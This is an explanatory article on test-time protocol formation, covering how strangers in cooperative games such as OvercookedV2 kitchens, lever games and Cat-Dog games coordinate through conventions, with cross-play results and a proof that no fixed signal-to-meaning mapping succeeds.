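# Test-time protocol formation: coordination tasks that no fixed convention can solve

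## Background: partners who share a goal but no conventions

In test-time protocol formation, partners who have never met work out a protocol during a shared task. A protocol is a convention for what their signals mean or who does which part of the work. "Test time" is a machine-learning term for the period of play with the actual partner, after all training or programming has ended. Most current research on the problem uses small cooperative games between software agents, though economists and philosophers worked on versions of it first.

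Suppose two cooks share a kitchen. The first sees a display showing whether the current order is onion soup or broccoli soup, and the second, who can't see it, does the cooking. They cannot speak, and neither knows anything about the other. The pair gains 20 points for each correct dish and loses 20 for each wrong one. The second cook can see the middle counter, so the first could try to signal the order by leaving an onion or some broccoli there, or by walking up and down in front of it. But the second cook can't be sure what an onion on the counter means. It could stand for the order, but it could equally mark the ingredient to avoid, or be there only because the first cook had nowhere else to put it.

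This kitchen is a simplified version of the ones in *OvercookedV2* (2025), by Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) derived from the video game Overcooked. The cooks are software agents on a grid, and each sees only the cells within a set distance. The onion is an arbitrary signal, one that has meaning only by convention. Some of the kitchens also offer a grounded signal, one whose meaning the environment guarantees. In these, the first cook can press a button that displays the recipe for a while, but pressing it loses points. In kitchens without the button, the cooks have to use onions as signals.

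### The formal model

Researchers usually describe such a task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In a Markov decision process, the situation changes step by step, and the next state depends only on the present state and the agents' actions. The process is partially observable because an agent may not see the whole state, and decentralised because each agent acts on its own observations. The model goes back to *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013), a paper from the early 2000s that was reposted in 2013.

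The notation here is close to that of *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026). There are $n$ agents and a set of states $\mathcal{S}$. In the kitchen, $n = 2$ and a state $s_t$ records where both cooks stand at step $t$, what is on every counter and in the pot, and what the order is. Agent $i$ receives a private observation $o_t^i$ and chooses an action $a_t^i$. The joint action $\mathbf{a}_t = (a_t^1, \dots, a_t^n)$ moves the environment to state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$ and gives all the agents a shared reward $R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$. An episode starts from a random state and lasts $T$ steps, and a discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count.

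What an agent has to go on is its action-observation history, the list of everything it has seen and done so far:

$$\tau_t^i = (o_0^i, a_0^i, o_1^i, \dots, a_{t-1}^i, o_t^i).$$

A policy $\pi^i(a_t^i \mid \tau_t^i)$ gives the probability of each action after each possible history. For two agents, the expected return of a pair of policies is

$$J(\pi^1, \pi^2) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right].$$

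The second cook never sees the order, so its policy cannot take the order as an input. The cook can learn about the order only from its history, which contains the partner's visible behaviour so far and, in kitchens that report it, whether the last dish was right. A policy can therefore prescribe one response to an onion on the counter at the start of the episode and the opposite response after a failed delivery. Such a policy is history-dependent, meaning that the behaviour adapts even though the rule stays fixed throughout the episode. A policy may also contain a fixed convention, but does not have to; a fixed convention is narrower, a mapping from signals to meanings that stays the same whatever the partner does.

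These problems are hard even when the partners are not strangers. Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best joint policy is complete for nondeterministic exponential time even with two agents, so no algorithm can always find it in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Their result assumes a single planner who writes the policies for the whole team. Two cooks who each write their own policy face a further difficulty that unlimited computing power would not remove. If several joint policies are equally good, each cook can calculate all of them and still not know which one the other has picked.

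### Conventions and the lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) isolates this difficulty in a one-move game with no hidden information. Two strangers each choose one of ten identical levers. They receive 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. If they could talk beforehand, they would score 1 every time. As strangers they can only choose at random, and the chance of a match is $10 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^2 = 0.1$. Thinking harder does not improve the odds, because when the other player is equally likely to pull any lever, every lever has the same chance of matching.

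The levers are symmetric, meaning that relabeling them does not change the game. Suppose instead that one lever gives a reward of 0.9 and the other nine give 1. If both players choose at random among the nine better levers, they match with probability 1/9, so their expected reward is about 0.11. If both choose the worse lever, they get 0.9 every time. Strangers do best by choosing the worse lever, because it is the only one of its kind and both players can identify it from the rules alone.

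"Always pull the third lever" would be a convention. The standard philosophical account of conventions is David Lewis's, from 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarizes a convention, on his account, as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. People who drive on the right do so because everyone else does, and driving on the left would work as well if everyone did that. Lewis also required common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that the others conform, knows that the others know it, and so on. Work on artificial agents uses the word more loosely, to mean one of several equally good ways to match signals or actions to meanings. Such a convention works only if the partners use the same one, so two agents can fail to coordinate even if each has a good convention.

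Lewis treated signals in the same way. *Convention for One* (2026) describes his simplest case. A sender sees which of two states holds and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Both players score 1 if the act fits the state. Two codes solve the game perfectly, and the players can use either one as long as they share it.

The cooks play this game repeatedly, with two recipes and two possible signals. Suppose each settles on one of the two codes by tossing a coin. Half of such pairs choose the same code and earn 20 points on every dish. In the other half, the second cook reads each signal backwards, so the pair loses 20 points on every dish. The average score is zero, the same as if the second cook ignored the counter and guessed.

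People can usually rely on shared knowledge or prior agreement to coordinate. An onion, for example, suggests onion soup. Hu and colleagues recall the puzzle of two friends who lose each other in New York City and must each guess where the other will go. Some answers stand out because of what both friends know about the city, and game theorists call these focal points. As examples of prior agreement, Chirra and colleagues mention players of the cooperative card game Hanabi, who settle beforehand how to interpret hints, and pick-up football teams, who settle who goes in goal. In the lever game, the levers have no shared names and the players have no chance to talk, so they can use neither focal points nor prior agreement.

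### Self-play and cross-play

Cooperative agents are usually trained by self-play, which hides the problem of coordinating without a shared convention. One training run controls both players and adjusts both policies to raise $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. In the lever game with ten identical levers, the two learners pull at random until they happen to match. The reward makes both more likely to pull that lever again, and soon they pull nothing else. Their self-play score, which is a policy's score with the partner it was trained with, is then 1, the maximum. A second run with different random numbers also reaches 1, but on another lever.

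*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out that in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, all optimal policies are interchangeable, at least against an optimal opponent. It therefore does no harm in chess, Go or poker if separate self-play runs learn different optimal policies. In cooperative games, optimal policies are not interchangeable, and the paper gives the example of robots that must swerve to avoid each other. Self-play teaches one pair to swerve left and another to swerve right, and when robots from separate runs meet, they crash half the time.

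Cross-play brings the mismatch to light. The tester trains several pairs independently, splits them up and lets members of different pairs play together. For two joint policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ from separate runs, the cross-play score is the average over the two ways of filling the roles:

$$J_{\mathrm{XP}}(\pi, \pi') = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi^1, \pi'^2) + J(\pi'^1, \pi^2)\right].$$

In the lever game, self-play scores of 1 go with an average cross-play score of 0.1.

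In other settings, a gap between self-play and cross-play scores is harder to interpret. Gessler and colleagues list three possible causes. Training may have gone badly in some runs. The policies may be brittle, so that a partner who merely takes a different route to the pot puts an agent into situations it never met in training. Or the conventions may be incompatible. Only the last is a coordination problem like the one in the lever game, and a low cross-play score alone is not enough to tell which cause is responsible.

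Chirra and colleagues call high cross-play scores between runs of the same algorithm necessary but not sufficient for coordination with strangers. If those runs cannot coordinate with each other, they are unlikely to coordinate with other partners. Even if they can, they may be relying on shared habits that a stranger lacks.

### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of independently designing agents that must cooperate at their first meeting. Hu and colleagues introduced it in 2020 with the example of self-driving cars from different firms, which have to deal with one another in new traffic situations every day. They asked which learning rule the firms should agree on, given that they cannot agree on behaviour case by case. In Treutlein and colleagues' restatement of the set-up, each designer trains a joint policy with the recommended algorithm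 and keeps only one agent from it. These agents then play a single episode together. The designers share the algorithm but have no common labels for actions or observations, so they cannot agree on "the third lever", for example. In game theory this is a problem of equilibrium selection, in which there are several good solutions and the players must separately arrive at the same one.

Ad hoc teamwork is the older and broader problem. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces it to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken, and Stone, Kaminka and colleagues stated it formally in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010). Their opening example is a cyclist who falls in a park abroad. The passers-by who run to help do not know who has a phone or knows first aid, and they do not all speak the same language. The challenge is to build one agent that can join such a group. To compare two candidates, Stone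 and colleagues start with a pool of possible teammates and draw a team that can already do the task. They replace one random member with each candidate in turn and record the scores. After many repetitions, the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate.

Researchers distinguish zero-shot coordination from ad hoc teamwork in different ways. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) treats zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards. Hu and Treutlein distinguish the two by the kind of partner involved. An ad hoc teammate may be of any kind, including one that nobody designed to work with strangers, whereas a zero-shot partner comes from a designer who was trying to solve the same problem. This distinction has blurred because later work on zero-shot coordination also includes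 human players and partners trained by other methods, according to *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025).

In the lever game with one 0.9 lever, the best choice depends on the partner. Suppose the pool consists of self-play agents, each stuck on one of the nine levers that pay 1. An ad hoc agent can do no better than to pull one of those nine and match one time in nine, and the 0.9 lever would earn it nothing. If the partner is instead built for zero-shot coordination, the 0.9 lever is the only sensible choice.

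For the cooks, who has to adapt depends on the partner. Mirsky and colleagues assume that the newcomer cannot rewrite its teammates' policies, though some teammates may adapt on their own. If the first cook will keep using the same code whatever happens, the second cook has to learn it (one-sided adaptation). If both cooks were built to deal with strangers, both may revise their codes at once (mutual adaptation), and the second cook is then trying to learn a code that may change while it does so.

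In zero-shot coordination, a policy fixed in training can still respond to a partner if it takes the history as input. Hu and colleagues contrast the setting with ad hoc teamwork, saying that the agents have no time to update their policies, but responding in this way requires no update. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) accepts that agents can adapt to each other in long episodes, provided that they do so at test time and within the episode. Treutlein and colleagues had gone further a year earlier, writing that in many settings the players need to introduce their conventions during the episode.

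Gessler and colleagues coined the phrase "test-time protocol formation" in 2025 for a class of OvercookedV2 kitchens in which "it is not possible to coordinate via a *fixed* policy". In economics, the underlying question dates from 1990, when Haller and Crawford asked in *Learning How to Cooperate* how players with identical preferences should play a coordination game repeatedly when neither knows which solution the other will choose.

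## Which tasks require a protocol formed during play

Gessler and colleagues define test-time protocol formation mostly by example. They built two kitchens that call for it and four that pose other problems. The differences between these kitchens imply five conditions:

- One partner has information that the other needs.
- Several codes would convey the information equally well.
- No grounded signal conveys it cheaply.
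- The partners get feedback, meaning evidence during play of whether a message got through.
- The task repeats often enough for learning a code to pay.

### The conditions in a guessing game

A smaller task, the Cat-Dog game from *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), makes it easier to see what each condition does. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a barrier, tries to guess which it is. Alice can turn on a light bulb on Bob's side or leave it off, and neither choice affects the score. She can also remove the barrier, which loses the pair 5 points, or end the game, which earns them 1 point. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong guess loses them 10. In the game as *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes it, Bob can also decline to guess and take half a point.

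Partners who share a code for the bulb earn 10 points. Strangers who rely on the bulb average zero, so they do better by removing the barrier, which deducts 5 points but guarantees the 10. Self-play agents in the 2021 experiment learned to use the bulb, and in cross-play about half of the pairings earned 10 points while the rest lost 10. Agents trained with off-belief learning, the method the paper introduces, removed the barrier instead and earned 5 points with every partner.

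Strangers can't form a protocol in this game, because it ends after one guess. Hayler and colleagues made this possible in Ad-Hoc Conventions, where the same partners play ten rounds. Bob now has to pick the correct lever, red or blue, and Alice can show him a square or a circle. If she gives up points to reveal the lever every round, the pair is sure of 50 points. She could instead use the shapes as signals from the first round. Bob's first guess then earns zero on average, but he learns what the signal meant whether he is right or wrong. If Alice keeps the same code, Bob gets the other nine rounds right and the average total is 90.

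Let $r$ be the reward for a right guess and also the penalty for a wrong one, $c$ the price of revealing the answer, and $n$ the number of rounds. Signalling beats revealing when

$$(n-1)\,r > n\,(r-c), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad n > \frac{r}{c}.$$

With $r = 10$ and $c = 5$, learning a code gives a net gain from the third round on. If revealing lost only 1 point, learning a code would just break even after ten rounds. Whether the penalty for a grounded signal counts as small therefore depends on how long the partners will play together.

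The calculation assumes that Bob finds out whether his guesses were right. Without that feedback, he would learn no more from ten rounds than from one, and Alice should reveal the lever every time.

If Bob could see the correct lever for himself, Alice would have nothing to tell him. For signals to be necessary, something in the task must also be random. Gessler and colleagues point out that otherwise the partners can follow a memorised sequence of actions and ignore what they observe. If a kitchen always served the same soup, the cooks would need no signals, even if only one of them could see the order. Partners with nothing to tell each other may still have to agree on who does what, as in the lever game. A shared history can help there too, but the protocol then concerns the choice of actions instead of the meaning of signals.

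Strangers can also coordinate without a shared history if one code is better than the others. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020), agents signal by moving their joints, which takes energy. Both partners know how much energy each movement takes, so both can use this to choose among codes that would otherwise be equally good. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) combines messages that take effort to send with meanings that differ in frequency. Suppose four orders in five are for onion soup, and one signal takes two steps and another takes ten. The better code uses the short signal for onion soup, and each stranger can work that out. This clue is missing in OvercookedV2, where every recipe is equally likely, so swapping the meanings of the two signals doesn't change the average number of steps.

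### The two test-time kitchens

Gessler and colleagues call their two kitchens Test-Time Protocol Formation Simple and Wide. The maps below follow CoGrid's *overcooked v2*, a later re-implementation, with simplified symbols. CoGrid's developers warn that their environments are not exact replicas, but the main objects' positions match the coordinates in programs that Chirra and colleagues published for the original kitchens.

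```
Simple          Wide

##m#####        ##Dp##
#  #p  1        1 B  1
R A#UB D        2    2
#  #p  2        #U#U##
##m#####        m A  m
                #    #
                ##R###
```

`A` and `B` are the cooks, `#` is a counter, `R` is the recipe display, `U` is a pot, `p` is a supply of plates and `D` is the delivery point. `1` and `2` are supplies of the two soup ingredients, and `m` is a supply of a third item.

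There are two recipes, each made of three units of a single ingredient. Cook B can reach everything needed to make and deliver both soups but cannot see the display. Cook A can see the display but can reach only the third item, which belongs to neither soup. A can use this item as a marker whose meaning depends on where it lies, since A has no onion to put on the counter as a request for onion soup.

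Each cook sees two cells in every direction. In the Simple kitchen they never see each other, because two columns of counters, plates and pot separate their rooms. From the column nearest the divide, B can see the three counters on A's side, and A can see the pot. Each counter either holds a marker or does not, so there are eight possible patterns. The pair could assign two different patterns to the two soups in $8 \times 7 = 56$ ways. Some of these codes take longer to lay out than others, but every code has a counterpart with the two meanings swapped.

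In the Wide kitchen, only one row of counters and pots separates the rooms, so B can see A when both stand next to that row, no more than two columns apart. Position and movement can then serve as signals. In a program that the language model Claude Fable 5.1 wrote for Chirra and colleagues, A asks for one soup by standing on the left and facing left, and for the other by standing on the right and facing right.

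Both cooks start each episode at random positions in their rooms. The environment picks one of the two recipes with equal probability and picks again after each successful delivery. An indicator shows the cooks when a delivery was correct, and they can use this grounded feedback to work out a code. They get several chances to use it. Pairs trained together average 145 points in the Simple kitchen and 194 in the Wide one. At 20 points a dish, that is about seven to ten correct dishes per episode.

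Gessler and colleagues added the 20-point penalty for a wrong dish to stop B from ignoring A and delivering the two soups in turn. By their own description, the recipe changes only after a correct delivery, so B learns from a wrong dish that the other soup is right. They put the expected return of this strategy at zero, which would be right if the recipe changed after every delivery. Instead, B gains 20 at once half the time, and otherwise loses 20 and then gains it back. That averages 10 points per order, or about 6.7 per dish, compared with 20 per dish for a pair that shares a code. B can therefore earn some reward from feedback alone, although most of the reward still depends on communication.

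The Wide kitchen also offers a way around signalling, because both cooks can reach the pots. In another of the programs from Claude Fable 5.1, if B has soup ready but has never received a usable signal, B leaves an empty plate on a shared counter. A, who knows the recipe, can fill the plate with the right soup and pass it back for delivery. A still has to understand what the plate is for, but the cooks need no code for the soups. The Wide kitchen therefore comes closer than the Simple one to having a grounded signal.

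### Kitchens where the meaning comes with the signal

The Grounded Coordination kitchens adapt the Cat-Dog game to Overcooked. In CoGrid's maps, the Simple version differs from the Simple test-time kitchen in one cell, where a button replaces the middle counter. Pressing it deducts 5 points and displays the recipe where B can see it. Gessler and colleagues also leave the delivery indicator off. Strangers can succeed by pressing the button for every order, for a net 15 points per correct dish.

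They could do better by using the button to teach a code. For the first order, A would press the button while putting a marker on a counter. B would learn what the marker means and could read later markers without further presses. Over seven dishes the pair would earn $7 \times 20 - 5 = 135$ points instead of $7 \times 15 = 105$. Gessler and colleagues also write that strangers need the button in these kitchens and should ideally form a protocol as well. The protocol improves the score here, whereas in the test-time kitchens the pair has few other ways to coordinate.

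The Demo Cook kitchens have no button or indicator, but both cooks can add ingredients to the same pot, so the informed cook shows the recipe by starting to make it. In the Simple version, a program by the model Claude Opus 5 has the informed cook put in the first ingredient, and the other cook then looks into the pot and fetches more of the same. Two strangers could in principle agree that an onion stands for broccoli soup, but the onion would spoil the soup. One reading of the action is therefore better than the other, because the action is part of the cooking. Of the six kitchens, the Demo Cook kitchens are the only ones where ordinary self-play agents averaged above zero in cross-play.

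### Failures that have nothing to do with codes

Gessler and colleagues built the Button Game to show that two agents can fail together even when they have nothing to agree on. Alice again sees a cat or a dog, and she presses one of $N$ buttons. If she presses button $a$, bulb $2a$ lights up on Bob's side for a cat and bulb $2a + 1$ for a dog. An even number therefore means a cat and an odd number a dog, whichever button Alice chooses. Bob earns the pair 10 points if he guesses right and loses them 10 if he guesses wrong.

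They trained ten pairs by self-play. Each pair did well on its own, but the agents failed with partners from other pairs. A Bob whose Alice always pressed button 0 had seen only bulbs 0 and 1, so he had never learned what to do about bulb 7. The researchers then trained another Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. This Bob saw every bulb in training and got a perfect score with all ten of the original Alices. One fixed rule for Bob was therefore enough to remove the cross-play failures, even though they had looked like a clash of conventions.

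The same question arises about the original Overcooked, which researchers had widely used to test coordination with people and unfamiliar agents. All players can see the whole kitchen, and there is no secret recipe. Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by ordinary self-play in each of its five layouts, and ten more with a wider range of starting positions. They collected these positions by letting all pairs of agents play together and saving every tenth state, then started later training episodes from them. Each agent still trained only with itself, for the same total number of steps as before.

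| Layout | Self-play / cross-play, ordinary training | Gap | Self-play / cross-play, wider starts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 2 | 259 / 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 0 | 277 / 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 118 | 269 / 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 61 | 200 / 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 104 | 184 / 140 | 44 |

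Two layouts had almost no cross-play gap to begin with. Training from a wider range of starting states nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination and removed more than half of it in Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the cross-play loss in Overcooked came from unfamiliar states.

The case is weaker for Coordination Ring, where a gap of 71 points remained between self-play and cross-play scores. Cross-play scores doubled, but self-play scores also rose because some agents found faster strategies. Part of the remaining gap may come from pairing fast agents with slower ones. All ten agents also drew their starting states from the same pool, which may have made their habits more similar as well as making them more robust, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

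Even so, a low cross-play score on the original Overcooked is weak evidence of incompatible conventions, and a method that raises the score may only have made its agents more robust. Researchers can check other benchmarks by repeating the training with a wider range of starting states. In the test-time kitchens, this left the average cross-play score below zero, so unfamiliar states don't fully explain the poor coordination there. Researchers can also look for a single fixed reply that works with every competent partner, as Bob's rule does in the Button Game, because partners don't need to form a protocol if such a reply exists.

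### Borderline cases

Some tasks give feedback but allow only one attempt. If Bob learns in the one-round Cat-Dog game that his guess was wrong, he has learned Alice's code too late to use it. With $n = 1$, signalling earns zero on average and removing the barrier earns 5, so removing the barrier is better with or without feedback.

A kitchen with a single order is less clear-cut. Cooking takes many steps, and A can watch the pot throughout. In programs that the model GPT-6 Astra wrote for the Simple test-time kitchen, A notes which ingredient B adds and can change the markers if it is the wrong one. B can take the change as a correction, because the recipe cannot have changed before a delivery. One of these programs also lets B put the unwanted dish aside instead of delivering it. The cooks can therefore correct a misunderstanding before they lose any points. The important factor is how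 often each partner can see the other's response and still act on it, which may happen several times in one delivery. A partner that never changes its markers, or never looks at them again, loses these chances.

Partners also don't need to form a protocol if the same code seems obvious to both, because they can use it from the first move. Hayler and colleagues found that language models often disagreed about which code was obvious. In one Cat-Dog game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, reasoned that a lit bulb usually means a cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the "natural convention" to be that it means a dog. Both models are older than those that wrote the kitchen programs. Alphabetical order is no more reliable as a guide, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

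Alphabetical order helped in one version of Tiny Hanabi, a two-move card game, and hurt in another. The first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can signal which by choosing action A or C. In a version with two equally good codes, programs written by different models nearly all used A for card 1 and C for card 2. They scored close to the maximum of 10, while a player who avoids signalling is guaranteed only 8. In the original version, only the opposite code, C for card 1 and A for card 2, earns the full 10. Strangers could have worked this out from the payoffs, but some programs kept to alphabetical order and cross-play scores fell.

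So whether such a task requires a protocol formed during play depends on the partners as well as the rules. Hayler and colleagues removed this dependence in a harder version of Ad-Hoc Conventions. Alice presses a button labelled "apple" or "banana", and Bob sees a square or a circle. The buttons and shapes are connected at random, and the connection stays fixed for all ten rounds, but neither player knows it. Alice never sees the shape and Bob never sees the button, so no label can suggest a code to both of them. To use signals, they have to learn from the results.

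The Simple test-time kitchen lies somewhere in between. Cook B's two ingredients are at the top and bottom of the room, which suggests a marker on the top counter for one soup and on the bottom counter for the other. One of the GPT-6 Astra programs starts from a code labeled "spatially aligned", presumably this one. It then tracks what B cooks and prioritizes any marker that has already led to the right soup.

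## Why a fixed convention fails, and in what sense a fixed policy can succeed

Gessler and colleagues say that strangers in the test-time kitchens cannot coordinate with a fixed policy. A simplified version of the game is enough to prove this if "fixed policy" means a fixed convention and nothing favours one code over another. Both conditions are needed because a fixed program with a memory can coordinate well, and partners who find the same code natural may not need to adapt.

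### The proof for two recipes

In the simplified game, the environment picks onion soup or broccoli soup with equal probability before every dish. Cook A sees the order and leaves one of two signals, $x$ or $y$. Cook B sees only the signal and delivers one of the soups. The pair gains 20 points if the soup matches the order and loses 20 if it doesn't. A uses one of two codes throughout. Code 1 uses $x$ for onion and $y$ for broccoli, and code 2 does the reverse.

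The argument assumes that A is equally likely to use either code. Treutlein and colleagues make a similar assumption in their formal account of strangers who share no labels. Each designer trains agents on a copy of the task in which the states, actions and observations are numbered at random, with every numbering equally likely. Two designers' agents may both learn the rule "signal 1 for recipe 1". If recipe 1 is onion soup in one copy and broccoli soup in the other, and the signals have the same numbers in both, the two rules are opposite codes.

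*Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* gives a different reason for the same premise. Relabelling an optimal pair of policies produces another optimal pair, so if nothing in the learning process favours particular labels, it should reach both pairs equally often across runs.

The other premise is that B's reading of the signals is a fixed convention. It may involve chance, but it is the same for every dish, whatever has happened before. Let $q(r \mid s)$ be the probability that B delivers soup $r$ after signal $s$, and write

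$$a = q(\text{onion} \mid x), \qquad b = q(\text{broccoli} \mid y).$$

If A uses code 1, B is right with probability $a$ on onion orders and $b$ on broccoli orders. The expected reward for a dish is 40 times the probability of being right, minus 20, so

$$V_1 = 40 \cdot \frac{a+b}{2} - 20 = 20(a+b-1).$$

If A uses code 2, an onion order produces the signal $y$, and B delivers onion soup with probability $1-b$. A broccoli order produces $x$, and B delivers broccoli soup with probability $1-a$. Therefore

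$$V_2 = 40 \cdot \frac{(1-b)+(1-a)}{2} - 20 = -20(a+b-1).$$

The two values add up to zero for every choice of $a$ and $b$, so B loses with partners who use one code whatever it gains with partners who use the other. If B always reads $x$ as onion and $y$ as broccoli, it earns 20 points a dish with half of its partners and loses 20 with the rest. If it follows that reading nine times in ten, it averages 16 points a dish with the first half and −16 with the rest. If it chooses between the two readings by coin toss, it averages zero with every partner.

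The proof also covers larger sets of signals. The 56 codes of the Simple test-time kitchen form 28 pairs with swapped meanings, and the calculation gives zero for each pair. The average is therefore zero even if A strongly prefers codes that are quick to lay out, as long as A is equally likely to use either code in a pair.

If one soup is more common than the other, B can earn points by always delivering it. When four out of five orders are for onion soup, this earns an average of 12 points a dish. A fixed reading of the signals can't improve on that. Over both codes, orders for either soup produce $x$ and $y$ equally often, so the odds are still four to one in favor of onion after either signal. In general, a fixed reading does no better on average than the best guess without any signal.

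In the real kitchens, unlike in the simplified game, an order stays until B delivers the right soup. This can only hurt a cook with a fixed reading, because the orders that B tends to get wrong last longest. A cook that always delivers onion soup averages zero when every dish has a fresh order. In the real kitchens, the first broccoli order lasts for the rest of the episode, and every further dish loses 20 points. This may partly explain why the self-play agents that Gessler and colleagues trained averaged −81 in cross-play in the Simple kitchen and −30 in the Wide one, instead of zero. The researchers saw some mismatched pairs stall completely and others deliver the wrong soup repeatedly. A cook that alternates between the two soups can score above zero in these kitchens, but it has to remember which soup it delivered last.

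### More than two recipes

With $m$ equally likely recipes and $m$ signals, there are $m!$ codes. If A and B each pick one at random, B reads any given signal correctly with probability $1/m$, and the expected reward per dish is

$$\frac{20}{m} - 20\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right) = 20\left(\frac{2}{m} - 1\right).$$

This is 0 for two recipes, about −6.7 for three and −10 for four. Some other OvercookedV2 kitchens have four recipes, one for each mixture of three ingredients that are each an onion or a piece of broccoli.

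No fixed reading does better. When A's code is random, each recipe produces each signal with probability $1/m$, so the chance that B is right is

$$\frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{s} \sum_{r} q(r \mid s) = \frac{m}{m^2} = \frac{1}{m},$$

since the probabilities for each signal add up to 1. With three or more recipes, a cook who can't learn the code would do best to deliver nothing at all. Delivering at random among four recipes would break even only if a wrong dish lost a third as much as a right one earns, or about 6.7 points.

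Lucky matches also become rarer as the number of recipes grows. Two random codes are identical half the time when there are two recipes, but only one time in 24 when there are four.

### What one remembered result changes

Now suppose there are two recipes and B remembers the result of the first delivery. As in the ten-round guessing game, the first attempt earns zero on average but reveals the code. Every later dish earns 20 points, for an average total of $20(n-1)$ over $n$ dishes. With more recipes, B may need several results to work out the whole code.

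Remembering past signals would not help B identify the code without also seeing the results. Code 1 with one sequence of orders produces the same signals as code 2 with every order swapped, and both sequences are equally likely. The two codes therefore remain equally probable however many signals B remembers.

The table gives expected scores over eight dishes, first averaged over A's two codes and then with whichever code is worse for B.

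| What B does | Average over both codes | With the worse code |
|---|---|---|
| Always reads $x$ as onion and $y$ as broccoli | 0 | −160 |
| Ignores the signals and tosses a coin | 0 | 0 |
| Reads $x$ as onion and $y$ as broccoli for the first dish, then uses the code that the result revealed | 140 | 120 |
| Tosses a coin for the first dish, then uses the code that the result revealed | 140 | 140 |

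On average, all fixed readings are equally bad. In the worst case, the coin toss is better than a definite reading, because it doesn't consistently get any code wrong. A cook who remembers one result does much better both on average and in the worst case.

A can adapt instead of B. If B always reads $x$ as onion, A can swap its own code after a wrong first dish, and the pair again earns 20 points on every later dish. The proof rules this out by assuming that A's code stays the same, so it shows that strangers need at least one partner who adapts. But if both swap after the same mistake, they are still mismatched.

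### What "fixed policy" can mean

A cook who remembers the first result also follows a fixed policy, but one that depends on history. The cook reads $x$ as onion until the first result arrives, then uses whichever code fits that result. Even an agent that retrains its neural network during play has a fixed policy in this sense, because its current weights depend only on its starting weights, its history and any random choices it has made.

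Some fixed policies can coordinate in these kitchens, if we count rules with memory as fixed policies. Chirra and colleagues tested programs whose code doesn't change once play begins, and those written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 172 points in cross-play in the Simple kitchen.

Gessler and colleagues need only the narrower claim that no fixed mapping from signals to meanings will work. They clearly mean this, because they contrast adapting at test time with "learning fixed conventions during training". Their own agents had a memory, in the form of a recurrent layer that carries information from one step to the next and resets each episode. An agent could, for example, remember the recipe after walking away from the display. But an agent can have a memory without ever using it to revise what a signal means, and these agents, which were fixed policies with memory, still failed with strangers.

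*Channel Randomisation Methods for Zero-Shot Communication* (Cope and Schoots, 2024) draws the same distinction. An agent's parameters can store one particular protocol or implement the general skill of setting up and interpreting one. A good score with the training partner may not show whether an agent has learned a single protocol or the general skill.

In one coordination game, a teacher and a student first see the same series of numbers, and the teacher sends a symbol for each. The teacher alone then sees one more number and sends a symbol for it, and the student has to name the number. If the teacher sends the same symbol throughout the first phase and the student still gets the last number right, the pair must be using a code stored from training, because the teacher has not taught one. But if the teacher uses a clear code from the start, a student who has just learned it gives the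 same answers as one who already knew it.

To keep the student from relying on a stored code, Cope and Schoots randomly relabel the symbols in each training episode. Every relabelling is equally likely, as the impossibility proof assumes. The teacher can keep a single mapping throughout, but the relabelling turns it into a different code each time, so the student has to learn a new code in every episode. The method raised scores for teachers paired with students from separate training runs.

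"Fixed" can also refer to a different problem, in which both partners run the same deterministic program, one without random choices. For example, two identical cooks work in mirrored halves of a kitchen with one plate, which only one of them should fetch. They start in matching states, see the same things and take the same action, so their states still match afterward. They can keep going for the plate and stepping back at the same time for the whole episode. Memory doesn't help, because they remember the same things.

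Computer scientists have studied this problem in networks of identical machines. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) gives the general result that equivalent machines in a symmetric network can all remain in the same state indefinitely if they run a deterministic program from the same starting state. *Using Time to Break Symmetry* (2018) considers two identical agents who move around a network and try to meet. If they start at the same moment from symmetric positions, no deterministic algorithm can bring them together. A meeting is always possible if their positions are not symmetric, and sometimes a difference in starting time is enough. Coin tosses can also break the symmetry, although *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* shows that no algorithm can guarantee that they will do so by a set time.

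Identical programs cause trouble when the partners have to do different things and nothing in their situations tells them apart. The test-time kitchens don't have this problem, because A has the display and B has the ingredients from the start. Running the same program would even help the cooks share a code, because both would have the same code in it.

### Partners who share a natural code

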